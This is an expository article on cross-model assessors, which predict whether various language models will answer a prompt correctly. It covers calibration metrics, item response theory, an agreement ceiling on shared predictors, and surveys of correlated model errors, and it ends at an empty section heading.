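# Cross-model assessors: one predictor of error for many language models

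## What an assessor is, and how one for many models differs from calibrating each model

An assessor is a model that estimates the probability that another AI system will get a given task right, or has got it right. The other system is usually a language model, because a language model's average score is a poor guide to where it fails. A model that answers 80% of a test correctly may miss an easy question and solve a hard one, and its users need to know whether it will get their particular question right. Most assessors cover a single language model. It is less clear whether one assessor can cover many, including models released after it was trained.

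Suppose an insurance company uses a language model to answer customers' questions about their policies. Its staff have graded several thousand of the model's past answers and trained an assessor on the grades. When the assessor puts the chance of a correct answer below 80%, a person answers instead. Then the provider retires that version of the model. This is common. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) describes how providers such as OpenAI retire old versions as new ones appear, forcing developers to update their applications. The new model is probably better on average, but the assessor learned to predict the old model's errors, and nobody has graded the new model's answers yet. The company can keep the assessor and hope that both models fail on much the same questions, pay for several thousand new grades, or look for an assessor that works across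 models.

### The definition, and what "valid" means

*Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) introduced the assessor, defined as a conditional probability estimator, R̂(r | π, μ). It estimates the probability of a result r, given a profile π of the system and a problem μ. The profile can hold any description of the system, such as its architecture or size. For a language model, the problem is usually a prompt, and the result is often 1 for success or 0 for failure. The title refers to the machine learning rule that nobody should train a system on the data that will later test it. The assessor is a separate model, so the system's test records (which system, which problem, what score) are the right training data for it. Ordinary evaluation averages these records into one number and discards the detail.

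The formula includes the profile π, so the definition covers an assessor for many systems. But the same paper proposes that every deployed system should come with its own assessor. In that case π is constant and can be left out of the formula, which leaves a single-model assessor.

The outcome an assessor predicts is called validity, meaning whether the output meets the standard set for the task. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, a January 2026 journal article, Zhou, Casares and colleagues treat validity as a random variable that can represent correctness, safety, fairness or any other measurable outcome. They give the example of six imaginary self-driving cars that each complete 62.5% of their journeys well, though only some of the cars are predictable. One car fails on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger who knows the route and the weather can tell in advance which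 trips to avoid. For two of the six, no simple pattern separates good trips from bad.

The article is the main statement of a programme its founders call "Predictable AI", which began with a preprint in October 2023. Its thesis is that developers should put predictability ahead of raw performance. Predictability alone is a poor goal, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for assessors, therefore scores a language model and its assessor together, by the share of prompts they can accept while keeping errors under a limit such as 5%. Hernández-Orallo is an author of all the works named so far, and much of the early evidence on assessors comes from him and his collaborators in Valencia and Cambridge.

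In most studies, validity means correctness, which may be judged by exact comparison with a reference answer or by another language model that is given the reference answer. An assessor learns to predict these judgments, including the mistaken ones.

### Before the answer or after it

A prompt-only assessor makes its prediction before the target model answers, while an answer-reading assessor also takes the answer as input. Zhou and colleagues call these "anticipative" and "reactive" assessors, and in their notation the reactive estimate also depends on the output o. Prediction is easier with the answer available, because a predictor that can work out the right answer can compare it with the target model's. But the target model must run first, so the prediction comes later and takes more compute.

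PredictaBoard admits only assessors that do not use the target model's output. Besides saving computation, Pacchiardi and colleagues give two reasons for this restriction. Such assessors do not depend, even implicitly, on a correct reference answer, and a persuasive wrong answer cannot mislead them. An assessor may still use the target model's internal activations on the prompt, in which case the model must process the prompt but need not generate any output.

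Assessors have many names in the literature. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) uses "correctness model" for any system that gives a confidence that a particular answer is correct, which makes it an answer-reading assessor. Its "answerless correctness model" is, as the paper notes, equivalent to a prompt-only assessor. A hallucination detector is an answer-reading assessor for which validity means that the answer is factually right or has support in a source text. Many such detectors use the target model's internal signals. "Verifier" and "filter" also usually mean an answer-reading assessor, while "rejector" can mean either kind. A router picks one model from a pool for each prompt. A router that does this by estimating every model's chance of success contains a cross-model assessor. Many routers instead choose a model directly, so they give no probability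 to check.

### Ranking and calibration

Two measures recur in nearly every study. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well the assessor ranks prompts. It is the probability that the assessor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt that the model got right than to a randomly chosen prompt that the model got wrong, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

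Calibration error measures how far an assessor's predicted probabilities are from the observed success rates. If the assessor is well calibrated, the model succeeds on 90% of the prompts that the assessor scores at 90%. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar probability, often ten. In each bin, they take the gap between the average predicted probability and the observed success rate. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it, so a perfect score is 0.

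An assessor can do very well on AUROC and very badly on ECE, or the reverse. If a model answers five of ten prompts correctly, and an assessor gives each success a probability of 0.95 and each failure 0.85, every success outranks every failure, so AUROC is 1. But the probabilities differ from the actual success rates by 0.05 in the upper group and 0.85 in the lower, which makes an ECE of 0.45. The insurance company, with its threshold of 80%, would accept all ten answers, including the five wrong ones. An assessor that gives 0.5 to every prompt has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help choose between prompts. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that a benchmark's average accuracy, used as a predictor for single prompts, also has an AUROC of 0.5, and is well calibrated only on prompts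 like those in the benchmark.

A third measure, the Brier score, combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The assessor that always answers one half gets 0.25, which is better than the 0.36 of the perfect ranker above, even though it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

Bad calibration is easier to repair than bad ranking. Post-hoc calibration uses graded answers held out from training to fit a rising curve from the assessor's scores to the observed success rates. In the example, the curve maps 0.95 to 1 and 0.85 to 0, which reduces the ECE to 0. The prompts stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Isotonic regression can fit any step function that never decreases, so it may turn neighbouring scores into ties but cannot reverse their order.

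Real predictors show the same pattern in a milder form. Xiao and colleagues tested an untrained baseline that asks a language model whether an answer is correct and takes the probability the model puts on the word "yes". On answers by Llama3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.807 with an ECE of 0.219, so it ranked answers fairly well, but its probabilities were off by more than 20 percentage points on average. For a trained predictor of the correctness of Google's Gemma3-27B, post-hoc calibration on 5% of the data cut the ECE from 0.029 to 0.016 and left the AUROC at 0.865.

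### An early demonstration

Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) describe *Reject Before You Run* as the first application of assessors to language models. The task was data wrangling, in which a language model puts messy dates, names, phone numbers and similar data into a standard format, given up to ten worked examples. The assessor was a small random forest of 100 decision trees. It received yes-or-no features of each string (such as whether it contains or starts with a digit) and some facts about the target model, but not the text itself.

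This assessor was already cross-model. It was trained on about 194,000 records from 26 models (four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 22 of Google's BIG-G models). On new prompts for the GPT-3 models, it reached an AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.929 for GPT-3's own confidence, meaning the probability that the model assigned to its output. The Brier scores were further apart, at 0.135 for the assessor and 0.110 for GPT-3's confidence. Most of that gap came from the calibration part of the score (0.024 against 0.005), and very little from the part that reflects how well the predictor separates successes from failures. Zhou and colleagues suggested post-hoc calibration as a remedy and left it for later work.

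To save money, they then tried not running GPT-3 on any prompt to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This rule rejected 5,340 prompts, about a fifth of the total. It avoided 46% of the failures and lost 226 correct answers, about 1.5% of all correct answers. That is a good result for a predictor that needs only roughly 1,450 comparisons per prompt. Still, GPT-3 would have answered 4.2% of the rejected prompts correctly, although the assessor had given each one less than a 1% chance. A company that needed accurate probabilities would have to correct them first.

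Pooled figures from this kind of study call for caution, because a predictor tested on a mix of strong and weak models can reach an AUROC well above 0.5 merely by giving higher probabilities to the strong ones. The 26 models here ranged in accuracy from about 1% to 69%. For one BIG-G family the pooled AUROC was 0.894, while its seven largest models individually scored between 0.833 and 0.885. The effect is small for the four GPT-3 models (0.901 to 0.918 individually), so the comparison with GPT-3's own confidence still holds. However, that result covers only one narrow task and relies on features that suit only that task.

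### How the target model enters the prediction

A single-model assessor needs no information about its target, because the target never varies. A cross-model assessor needs a profile π that describes each target model, and this profile is the hard part.

The simplest choice is to leave out the model's profile. A prompt-only assessor without a profile gives every model the same probability on a given prompt, so it can learn which prompts are hard in general but not which models are more likely to fail on them. When Zhou and colleagues removed both the model's identity and its size from the data-wrangling assessor, AUROC fell from about 0.916 to below 0.87, and part of that loss must come from mixing strong and weak models. The omission matters less for an answer-reading assessor, because the answer carries traces of the model that wrote it.

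The next option is to give the assessor the target model's name. Xiao and colleagues include it in the text that their predictor receives, along with the prompt and the answer. In the *General Scales* study, Zhou and colleagues first built a separate assessor for each of 15 language models. These assessors used ratings of each prompt on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or specialist knowledge it demands, plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They then trained one "universal" assessor on all the records, with the model's identifier as an extra input. Its average AUROC on new prompts was 0.838, against 0.839 for the separate assessors, and its ECE was 0.020, against 0.011. One assessor could therefore replace fifteen with almost no loss in ranking and a small loss in calibration. Training on fifteen times as much data did not improve either measure, which is a little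 surprising if models fail in similar ways.

A model's name or other identifier gives an assessor no information about a model that was not in the training records. Descriptions should generalise better to new models, and in the data-wrangling study the number of parameters did work slightly better than the identifier. But developers describe their models in no standard way, and for proprietary models they often publish neither the size nor the training data. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore used a behavioural profile, giving their generic assessor the new model's successes and failures on about 100 reference prompts as input. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can collect such a profile.

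The remaining choice is to use the model's internal signals. As a language model processes a question, it computes long vectors of numbers, called hidden states, and a small classifier can learn to predict from them whether the answer will be correct. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained such classifiers on a model's own hidden states and on those of other models, to test whether a model's own states contain information that the others lack. Internal signals describe a target model in the most detail, but they are the hardest to get because most commercial providers do not release them. Their format also differs between models, so a classifier trained on one model's vectors can't be used directly on another's.

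### Calibrating each model, and what happens when the model changes

Calibrating a language model usually means fitting a curve from the model's own confidence score to its success rate. The score is either the probability the model gives its answer or a percentage it states in words. Each model has its own curve. One can also fit a curve to the scores of a separate assessor, and the ten prompts from before show what such a curve can and cannot do when the provider swaps the model.

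Suppose the company has fitted the correction, which now maps a raw score of 0.95 to certain success and 0.85 to certain failure. The assessor sees only the prompt and has no profile of the model, so its scores stay the same when the model changes. The table gives two invented replacements for the model.

| Target model | Correct, of the five prompts scored 0.95 | Correct, of the five prompts scored 0.85 | AUROC | ECE with the old correction |
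|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Replacement A | 5 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Replacement B | 2 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Replacement A is a better model that still fails only where the old one failed. The old ranking of prompts mostly holds, but the old correction now greatly underestimates the model's accuracy on the hard prompts. A modest number of new grades would fix that. Replacement B is as accurate as the old model, five out of ten, so a company that watches only the average would notice no change. But it fails on different prompts. The best-fitting non-decreasing curve is a flat line at 50%, which matches the average but doesn't distinguish one prompt from another. Recalibration can correct the level of the predictions, but it can't identify which prompts the new model gets wrong. That information has to come from the new model's own record, its internal signals,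 or the records of other models. A cross-model assessor relies on the last of these.

The two approaches also need very different amounts of data. A calibration curve has few parameters, and Xiao and colleagues set aside 5% of their data for it, about 700 graded answers. Each of their single-model predictors trained on nearly 10,000. In the *General Scales* study, a new model must answer 16,108 test items before it can have its own assessor, which can take hundreds or thousands of hours on GPUs for a large model. A cross-model assessor needs more records than any of these, but they come from earlier models and may already be public. PredictaBoard took the results of 38 models from a public leaderboard.

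Calibrating a model's own confidence requires access to that confidence, which is not always available. Zhou and colleagues could not compare their assessor with the BIG-G models' confidence because the logs did not contain it. Even when confidence is available, it may be poor, since later training to follow human preferences can damage a model's calibration, as Zhou and colleagues note in the 2026 article. It is also available only after the model has run, whereas a prompt-only assessor needs nothing from the target model when it makes a prediction.

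For each target model in the *General Scales* study, the random forest on demand ratings trained in 4 seconds on a laptop chip, while a fine-tuned language model needed about 300 hours on a graphics processor to reach the same average AUROC, 0.84. But the ratings come from another language model, GPT-4o, which must judge every new prompt on 18 separate scales. If the target is a small, inexpensive model, running it and checking the answer may well cost less than getting the ratings.

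Strictly speaking, a calibration curve and a single-model assessor both stop being valid when the provider replaces the model. How much of a cross-model assessor remains valid is less settled than the programme's early language implied. The 2023 preprint of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* contrasts its approach with uncertainty estimation by a model itself, and states that predictable AI "is not model-dependent and can be applied to other AI systems". The journal version instead claims that the approach works with any AI paradigm. The later wording is safer, because it is true almost by definition that one can build an assessor for any system. It is a much stronger, empirical claim that an assessor already built for some systems will work on the next one.

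A user can combine the two by using a cross-model assessor for the ranking and adding a small correction for each model, as Xiao and colleagues do with their predictor trained on several models' answers. The main practical question is then how many graded answers each new model requires before the predictions are good enough to act on. A new single-model assessor needs thousands, while advocates of cross-model assessors hope to need only a hundred or so, or none.

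### New prompts, new models, or both

Claims that an assessor "generalises" can refer to three different tests, and papers do not always make clear which one they ran.

A test on new prompts uses models the assessor saw in training and prompts it did not. The data-wrangling study is of this kind. When the pool has several models, randomly splitting the records can put a prompt in the training data with one model's result and in the test data with another's. This makes the assessor look better than it is, because one model's result on a prompt shows a good deal about how hard that prompt will be for another. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept each test prompt out of training for all 26 models. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) did the same with 255 model configurations per dataset.

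Even when the target model stays the same, assessors also predict less well as prompts differ more from those in training. In the *General Scales* study, assessors built on demand ratings had an average AUROC of 0.84 on new prompts from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks absent from training, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks absent from training. Their ECE rose from 0.01 to 0.02 and then 0.04. Assessors that used the text of the prompt declined more. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) also reports that prediction across scenarios is substantially harder than prediction within one, and warns against using such methods in place of direct tests on representative data.

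In a test on new models, earlier models have already answered the prompts. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, works in this setting. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of who answered which questions correctly. It can then estimate a new model's ability from a few answers and predict the model's results on the remaining questions, which helps cut the cost of benchmarks. In its traditional form, it can't predict results on a question that no earlier model has answered, and most customers' questions are new in this way.

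Only the test on new prompts and new models together matches the insurance company's position, in which the model has no long record and the prompt has none. In the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, the assessor must predict the success of m^new on p^new from a short profile of the model and the text of the prompt. Good results on new prompts or new models separately do not guarantee good results on both together. The universal assessor in the *General Scales* study, for instance, was tested on new tasks and new benchmarks, but not on any model beyond the original fifteen.

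## Theory: what a shared predictor can and cannot capture

One assessor can predict errors for many models only to the extent that the models fail on the same prompts. Records of old models are nearly as useful as records of the new model if the same prompts are hard for every model, but much less useful if each model has its own weak spots. Item response theory expresses this in formulas, which we can use to work out what a shared assessor can get right and what it must miss.

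### One order of difficulty for every model

The simplest of these formulas is the Rasch model, which bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, apply it to language models:

P(correct) = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the target model's ability, δ is the prompt's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for coding agents, with one ability for the language model and another for the software around it.

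The formula is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because the log-odds of success are θ − δ. If two prompts have difficulties δ₁ and δ₂, any one model's log-odds on them differ by (θ − δ₁) − (θ − δ₂) = δ₂ − δ₁. The model's ability θ cancels out, so the easier prompt has the better chance of success with every model, weak or strong, including models that do not exist yet.

AUROC within one model depends only on how the assessor orders the prompts. If the Rasch model holds, the best order is the same for every model, and an assessor that has found it gains nothing in AUROC from the model's name. (The AUROC can still vary from model to model, because the same ranking meets a different mix of successes and failures.) The name changes only the probabilities, as in this example with invented numbers:

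| Prompt | Difficulty | Weak model (ability 0) | Strong model (ability 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 73% | 95% |
| B | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| C | 2 | 12% | 50% |

The log-odds rise by exactly 2 on every prompt from the weak model to the strong one, but the percentages rise unevenly, by 22 points on A and 38 points each on B and C. A correction for a new model should therefore add a constant to the log-odds, not to the percentages.

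Real results fit this crude formula fairly well. Truong and colleagues fitted it to the results of 183 language models on 78,712 questions from 22 datasets, holding out a fifth for testing. With a single ability per model, the average AUROC on the held-out results was 0.83. Much of the predictive power came from the questions' difficulties, and less from the models' abilities.

In another test, they estimated a model's ability from 50 questions and predicted its results on 50 others. The AUROC was 0.78, against 0.5 for the model's average score, which cannot rank questions. Ability does not affect the ranking of questions within one model, so the 0.78 must come from the question difficulties, and a badly wrong estimate of ability would have given the same result. It is therefore doubtful that the test shows, as they suggest, that the Rasch ability generalises better than the average score.

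### Calibrated on the pool, wrong for each model

Suppose two models answer the same prompts, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. An assessor that always predicts a 75% chance of a correct answer is perfectly calibrated on the pooled results, but its prediction is 15 points too low for the stronger model and 15 points too high for the weaker one. With a threshold of 80%, the insurance company would hand every question to its staff, including those that the stronger model would almost always get right, and if it lowered the threshold to 70%, it would accept every answer from the weaker model, even though four in ten are wrong.

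The pooled success rate also depends on each model's share of the answers. If the stronger model supplies four fifths of them, the pooled rate is 84%, and the same assessor is 9 points too low for the pool, though neither model has changed. An assessor that receives the model's name can predict 90% for one model and 60% for the other. On the evenly mixed pool, this lowers the Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.165, and the difference is the square of the shared assessor's 15-point error on each model.

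Levels can shift like this between versions of one product. Truong and colleagues fitted abilities to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark where a success is a safe response. The June 2023 version had an ability of 0.99, and the November 2023 version had 0.02. On a prompt of difficulty 0, the chance of a safe response therefore fell from 73% to about 50%. An assessor that kept its old probabilities would overestimate that chance by more than 20 percentage points, even if its ranking were still perfect.

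Under the Rasch model, correcting an assessor takes few graded answers because only the language model's ability is unknown. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the Fisher information that each graded answer provides about that ability. In the Rasch case, it is p(1 − p) for a prompt with success probability p. The standard error of an unbiased estimate is at least one over the square root of the total information. A hundred graded answers at p = 0.5 provide 25 units, so the error is about 0.2 in log-odds, or 5 percentage points at the middle of the scale. With 25 answers, it is about 10 points. These calculations assume that the difficulties are already accurate, but they explain why a hundred grades might be enough to correct an assessor when training one takes thousands.

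A description of the model might even be enough to estimate its ability without any grades. Truong and colleagues predicted ability from the computation used to train a model, for the 77 models where they could find that figure. The AUROC was 0.82 on models and questions outside the fit and 0.84 on those inside it. AUROC is a weak test here because the ranking depends mostly on the questions' difficulties. Calibration error for each new model would have been better.

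### How prompts change places

The Rasch model assumes that every prompt separates strong from weak models equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each prompt a slope α:

P(correct) = σ(α(θ − δ))

A steep slope means that success depends heavily on ability. If two prompts have different slopes, which one is harder can depend on the model. Suppose prompt A has slope 0.5 and difficulty 0, and prompt B has slope 2 and difficulty 1 (again, invented numbers). A model of ability 0 has a 50% chance of success on A and 12% on B. A model of ability 2 has a 73% chance on A and 88% on B. The two curves cross at an ability of about 1.33, so B is harder for models below that point and easier for models above it.

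Guessing has a similar effect. A weak model may do better on a very hard question with four options, where a random guess has a 25% chance of being right, than on a moderately hard question with no options. A strong model may do better on the moderately hard question.

Even when prompts' difficulty curves cross, so that their order of difficulty changes with ability, two models of equal ability have the same order. A shared assessor therefore needs only its target's overall ability. Such crossings are normal in human testing. Sijtsma and van der Ark (2021) write in *Advances in nonparametric item response theory for scale construction in quality-of-life research* that a common order of difficulty is rare for a whole set of items. In their example, 759 patients answered 15 questions about climbing stairs. The curves crossed, though the order was roughly stable for five of the six aspects of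 climbing that they compared.

Truong and colleagues found that adding slope and guessing parameters to the Rasch model did not improve it for language models. They suspect that 183 language models were too few to estimate the extra parameters, so the result is weak evidence that the slopes are equal.

Several abilities cause more trouble. In the multidimensional version, each model has a list of abilities Θ, and each prompt has a list of weights K for how much it draws on each ability:

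P(correct) = σ(α(Θ·K − δ))

The product Θ·K is the sum of a language model's abilities, each multiplied by its weight. For two prompts with the same slope, the difference in log-odds is α[Θ·(K₁ − K₂) − (δ₁ − δ₂)]. If the prompts draw on the same abilities with the same weights, K₁ equals K₂ and the difference is the same for every language model, as in the Rasch model. Otherwise the order of the prompts can depend on the language model, but it reverses only where a difference in strengths outweighs the gap in difficulty. A shared ranking can therefore hold even for quite specialised language models if some prompts are far harder than others.

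Suppose half the prompts need only arithmetic and half need only law, all with difficulty 1 and slope 1. One model has ability 2 in arithmetic and 0 in law, and the other has the reverse. Each model has a 73% chance of answering correctly in its good subject and 27% in its bad one, so both average 50%. An assessor that has each model's abilities reaches an AUROC of 0.73 for each. Without them, its AUROC across the two models can average no more than 0.5. If it learned from the arithmetic specialist alone, its AUROC on the law specialist is 0.27, which is worse than guessing. Recalibrating its scores with an increasing function can't improve this, and neither can adding the models' average scores, because they are identical.

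Because this formula uses a sum, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) compares it with a version that multiplies a separate chance of success for each ability. In that version, if a task needs two abilities and the model's chances are 90% and 30%, its chance of completing the task is 27%. For such tasks, an assessor needs to identify the model's weakest ability, which a high overall score can hide.

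### How many abilities there are

Krumdick and colleagues collected the results of 65 models on 163 tasks. One factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and the data supported at most three factors. This favours shared prediction, but the models ranged from half a billion parameters to large commercial systems, and general ability is bound to dominate in such a mixed group. The smaller factors probably matter more when a company replaces one leading model with another, because the two have similar general ability.

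With 16 graded answers from a new model, the versions with one and with several abilities were about equally accurate at predicting its average scores on tasks it had not attempted. With 128, the version with several abilities was better on every task. Apparently, it takes enough graded answers to learn more about a model than its overall level. Average scores are also easier to predict than results on single prompts, because prediction errors on single prompts partly cancel in the average.

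Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied results on single prompts from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Their formula places models and prompts on a map and lowers a model's log-odds of success by its distance from the prompt. For 100 models, they compared this with a predictor that had a separate level for each model on each combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map lowered the Brier score on held-out results from 0.112 to 0.105, a modest gain which shows that models differ in ways even detailed averages don't capture. The test covered only models and prompts already in the data.

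Some of these differences have little to do with knowledge. On 250 puzzles about who is lying, BgGPT was right on all 122 whose answer was "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose answer was "No". Hebrew-Gemma had exactly the opposite record. Apparently BgGPT always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "No", although the data include only the grades, not the answers. Such a habit matters as much for predicting errors as a real difference in skill does.

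Psychometricians test for this kind of difference using differential item functioning, which checks whether one group of test-takers succeeds on a given prompt more often than equally able members of another group. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses it to compare models from different developers on HarmBench, a safety benchmark. If a prompt shows such a difference, a shared estimate of its difficulty will be inaccurate for at least one developer's models.

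### The agreement ceiling

A stricter limit follows from simple counting, without any of these formulas. Let a be the share of prompts on which two models agree in correctness, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. A prompt-only assessor without a profile must make the same prediction for both models. Where they agree, that prediction can be right for both. Where they disagree, it is right for exactly one of them. Its mean accuracy over the two models is therefore at most

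a × 1 + (1 − a) × ½ = (1 + a)/2

Swap experiments have found that models agree on 75 to 80% of prompts, which puts the ceiling on a shared predictor's accuracy between 87.5% and 90%.

On the disagreement subset, each success for one model is a failure for the other. The assessor's mean accuracy across the two models is therefore exactly 50%, no matter how good it is or how much data it learned from. Its mean AUROC is also exactly 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.7 for the first model means 0.3 for the second. The safest probability to give on these prompts is 50%.

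Luo and colleagues report that a small Phi-3 model and a much larger DeepSeek model answered 3,253 and 3,239 of 5,761 prompts correctly. Although these totals are nearly equal, exactly one model was right on 2,158 prompts. The models were both right or both wrong on the other 62.5%, so a shared predictor can be at most 81% accurate across the two. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about 51%, so they share some difficulty, but not much. On the puzzles about liars, BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma never agreed, so the limit for that pair is 50%.

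The limit applies to the average of the two models, so an assessor can exceed it on one model by doing worse on the other. At 80% agreement, a flawless assessor for the insurance company's old model would be right about that model every time and about its replacement 80% of the time, which also averages 90%. Training on both models' records could spread the errors more evenly but could not raise the average.

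Agreement rates are hard to interpret without the models' accuracies, and they become less informative as models approach a perfect score. When two models agree on 80% of prompts, a shared assessor can be at most 90% accurate. If each model is right 90% of the time and they are never wrong on the same prompt, an assessor that always predicts success already reaches that ceiling, because there are no shared errors to find. If each model is right only 60% of the time, the assessor has far more to learn, because both models are wrong on 30% of prompts and always predicting success is only 60% accurate.

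With more than two models, the best shared prediction for each prompt is the majority outcome. If seven of ten models get a prompt right, a single prediction can be correct for at most seven of them. The highest accuracy a shared predictor can reach is therefore the share of models in the majority, averaged over all prompts.

### What raises the ceiling

The argument assumes that the assessor receives the same input for both models. Adding the model's name to the input removes the limit in principle, because the assessor can then make a different prediction for each model on the same prompt. In practice, this works only for models in the training records.

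A profile can work for a new model, but only if it separates models that behave differently. If two models have the same profile, the ceiling applies to them again. Size, for example, would not separate OpenBuddy and Smaug, two models in Luo and colleagues' data. Both are versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, and their scores differ by seven prompts out of 5,761. But OpenBuddy is better at putting adjectives in the right order, while Smaug is better at a kind of logic puzzle. A behavioural profile that included both kinds of prompt might separate them, but one with only general-knowledge questions probably would not.

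Giving the assessor the target model's answer removes the limit, even without a description of the model. A consistent grader gives identical answers to a prompt the same grade. So when one model is right and another is wrong, their answers must differ, and the assessor could use that difference to tell them apart. An assessor that could recognise every correct answer would be perfect for all models, including future ones. A real assessor is limited by how well it can judge answers, which may become a serious problem when the target model is more capable than the assessor.

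### What experiments should find

Where difficulty is mostly shared across models, an assessor trained on other models should rank prompts by a new model's chance of error almost as well as one trained on the new model itself. Its probabilities should be off in a consistent direction, and a few dozen graded answers from the new model should be enough to correct most of that error. Adding the new model's name to the assessor's input should improve calibration and AUROC on pooled results more than it improves AUROC within each model.

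When models have different strengths, the ranking itself should get worse, and adding records from more models should not fix it unless the assessor also receives information specific to the new model. The disagreement subset is the most direct test of this, because a prompt-only assessor without a profile can't beat chance there on average. Any success must come from the profile, the answer or the model's internal signals.

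A shared assessor can also fail for reasons unrelated to sharing. The formulas assume each prompt's difficulty is known, but a real assessor must estimate it from the text. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* measures how well a predictor ranks models on one question separately from how well it ranks questions for one model. When the predictor moved to a different kind of task, its ranking of questions for one model often fell close to chance, even at the 90th percentile of models. The predictor had a separate set of abilities for every model, so a lack of information about the model can't explain this result. It had not learned what makes the new questions hard, and a single-model assessor could fail in the same way. A fair experiment therefore tests a shared assessor and a single-model assessor on the same new prompts, and attributes only the difference in their performance to sharing.

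## Surveys of many models: how far their failures and their confidence coincide

Several surveys test whether the same questions are hard for different models by comparing the results of up to 349 models on a shared set of questions. Models fail on the same questions far more often than chance would predict, and strong models resemble each other most. One survey also compares the models' confidence, which mostly reflects how hard a question looks to models in general.

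### Failing together, and failing in the same way

Two models can be wrong on the same questions, and they can also give the same wrong answers. A prompt-only assessor relies on models failing on the same questions, whatever wrong answers they give. Shared wrong answers matter when the assessor is a language model that reads the answer, because it may accept a mistake that it would have made too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure these separately. Among the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, they count how often both are wrong, and then how often the two wrong answers match.

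The best-known figures on matching answers come from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The paper used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%.

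These rates don't measure how often two models are wrong together, so they can be high even if there are few questions that every model gets wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports such a case with 15 models. On average, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

When models make the same mistakes, they grade each other less accurately. Kim and colleagues used the answers of each provider's strongest model as an answer key, and each of these judges overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider. When models give different wrong answers, though, agreement between them is good evidence that an answer is right. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took twelve candidate answers per question from one model and chose among them by agreement with other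 models. On every benchmark that still left room for improvement, this beat every other selection method the paper tested, except choosing with knowledge of the right answer.

For failures on the same questions, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency. It takes the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, c_obs, and compares it with the share that two unrelated models of the same accuracies would reach, c_exp:

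k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models agree on 80% of questions. If each is right 60% of the time, chance alone gives 52% agreement and k is 0.58. If each is right 90% of the time, chance gives 82% and k is −0.11. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, has the same form but uses the probability each model assigns to each option, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

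The plain correlation between two models' errors (1 for wrong, 0 for right) is the easiest measure to convert into an assessor's AUROC. If two models have the same error rate and one model's errors are used to predict the other's, the AUROC is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

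That prediction uses the other model's graded result on the same question, which isn't available for a new question. A high correlation therefore makes a cross-model assessor plausible but is not a test of one. It also doesn't set an upper limit on how well an assessor can predict errors, since the records of many models may allow better predictions than the record of one.

Kohli also reports that shared difficulty explains only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy under majority vote and the accuracy that independent judges would have reached. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each item, so this result does not rule out shared assessors, which can also learn what is hard for models but easy for people. For example, when all nine judges were wrong, about half of their mistakes were seeing a contradiction where there was none, and an assessor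 could learn from graded answers which sentences lead to this mistake.

### Whether similarity rises with capability

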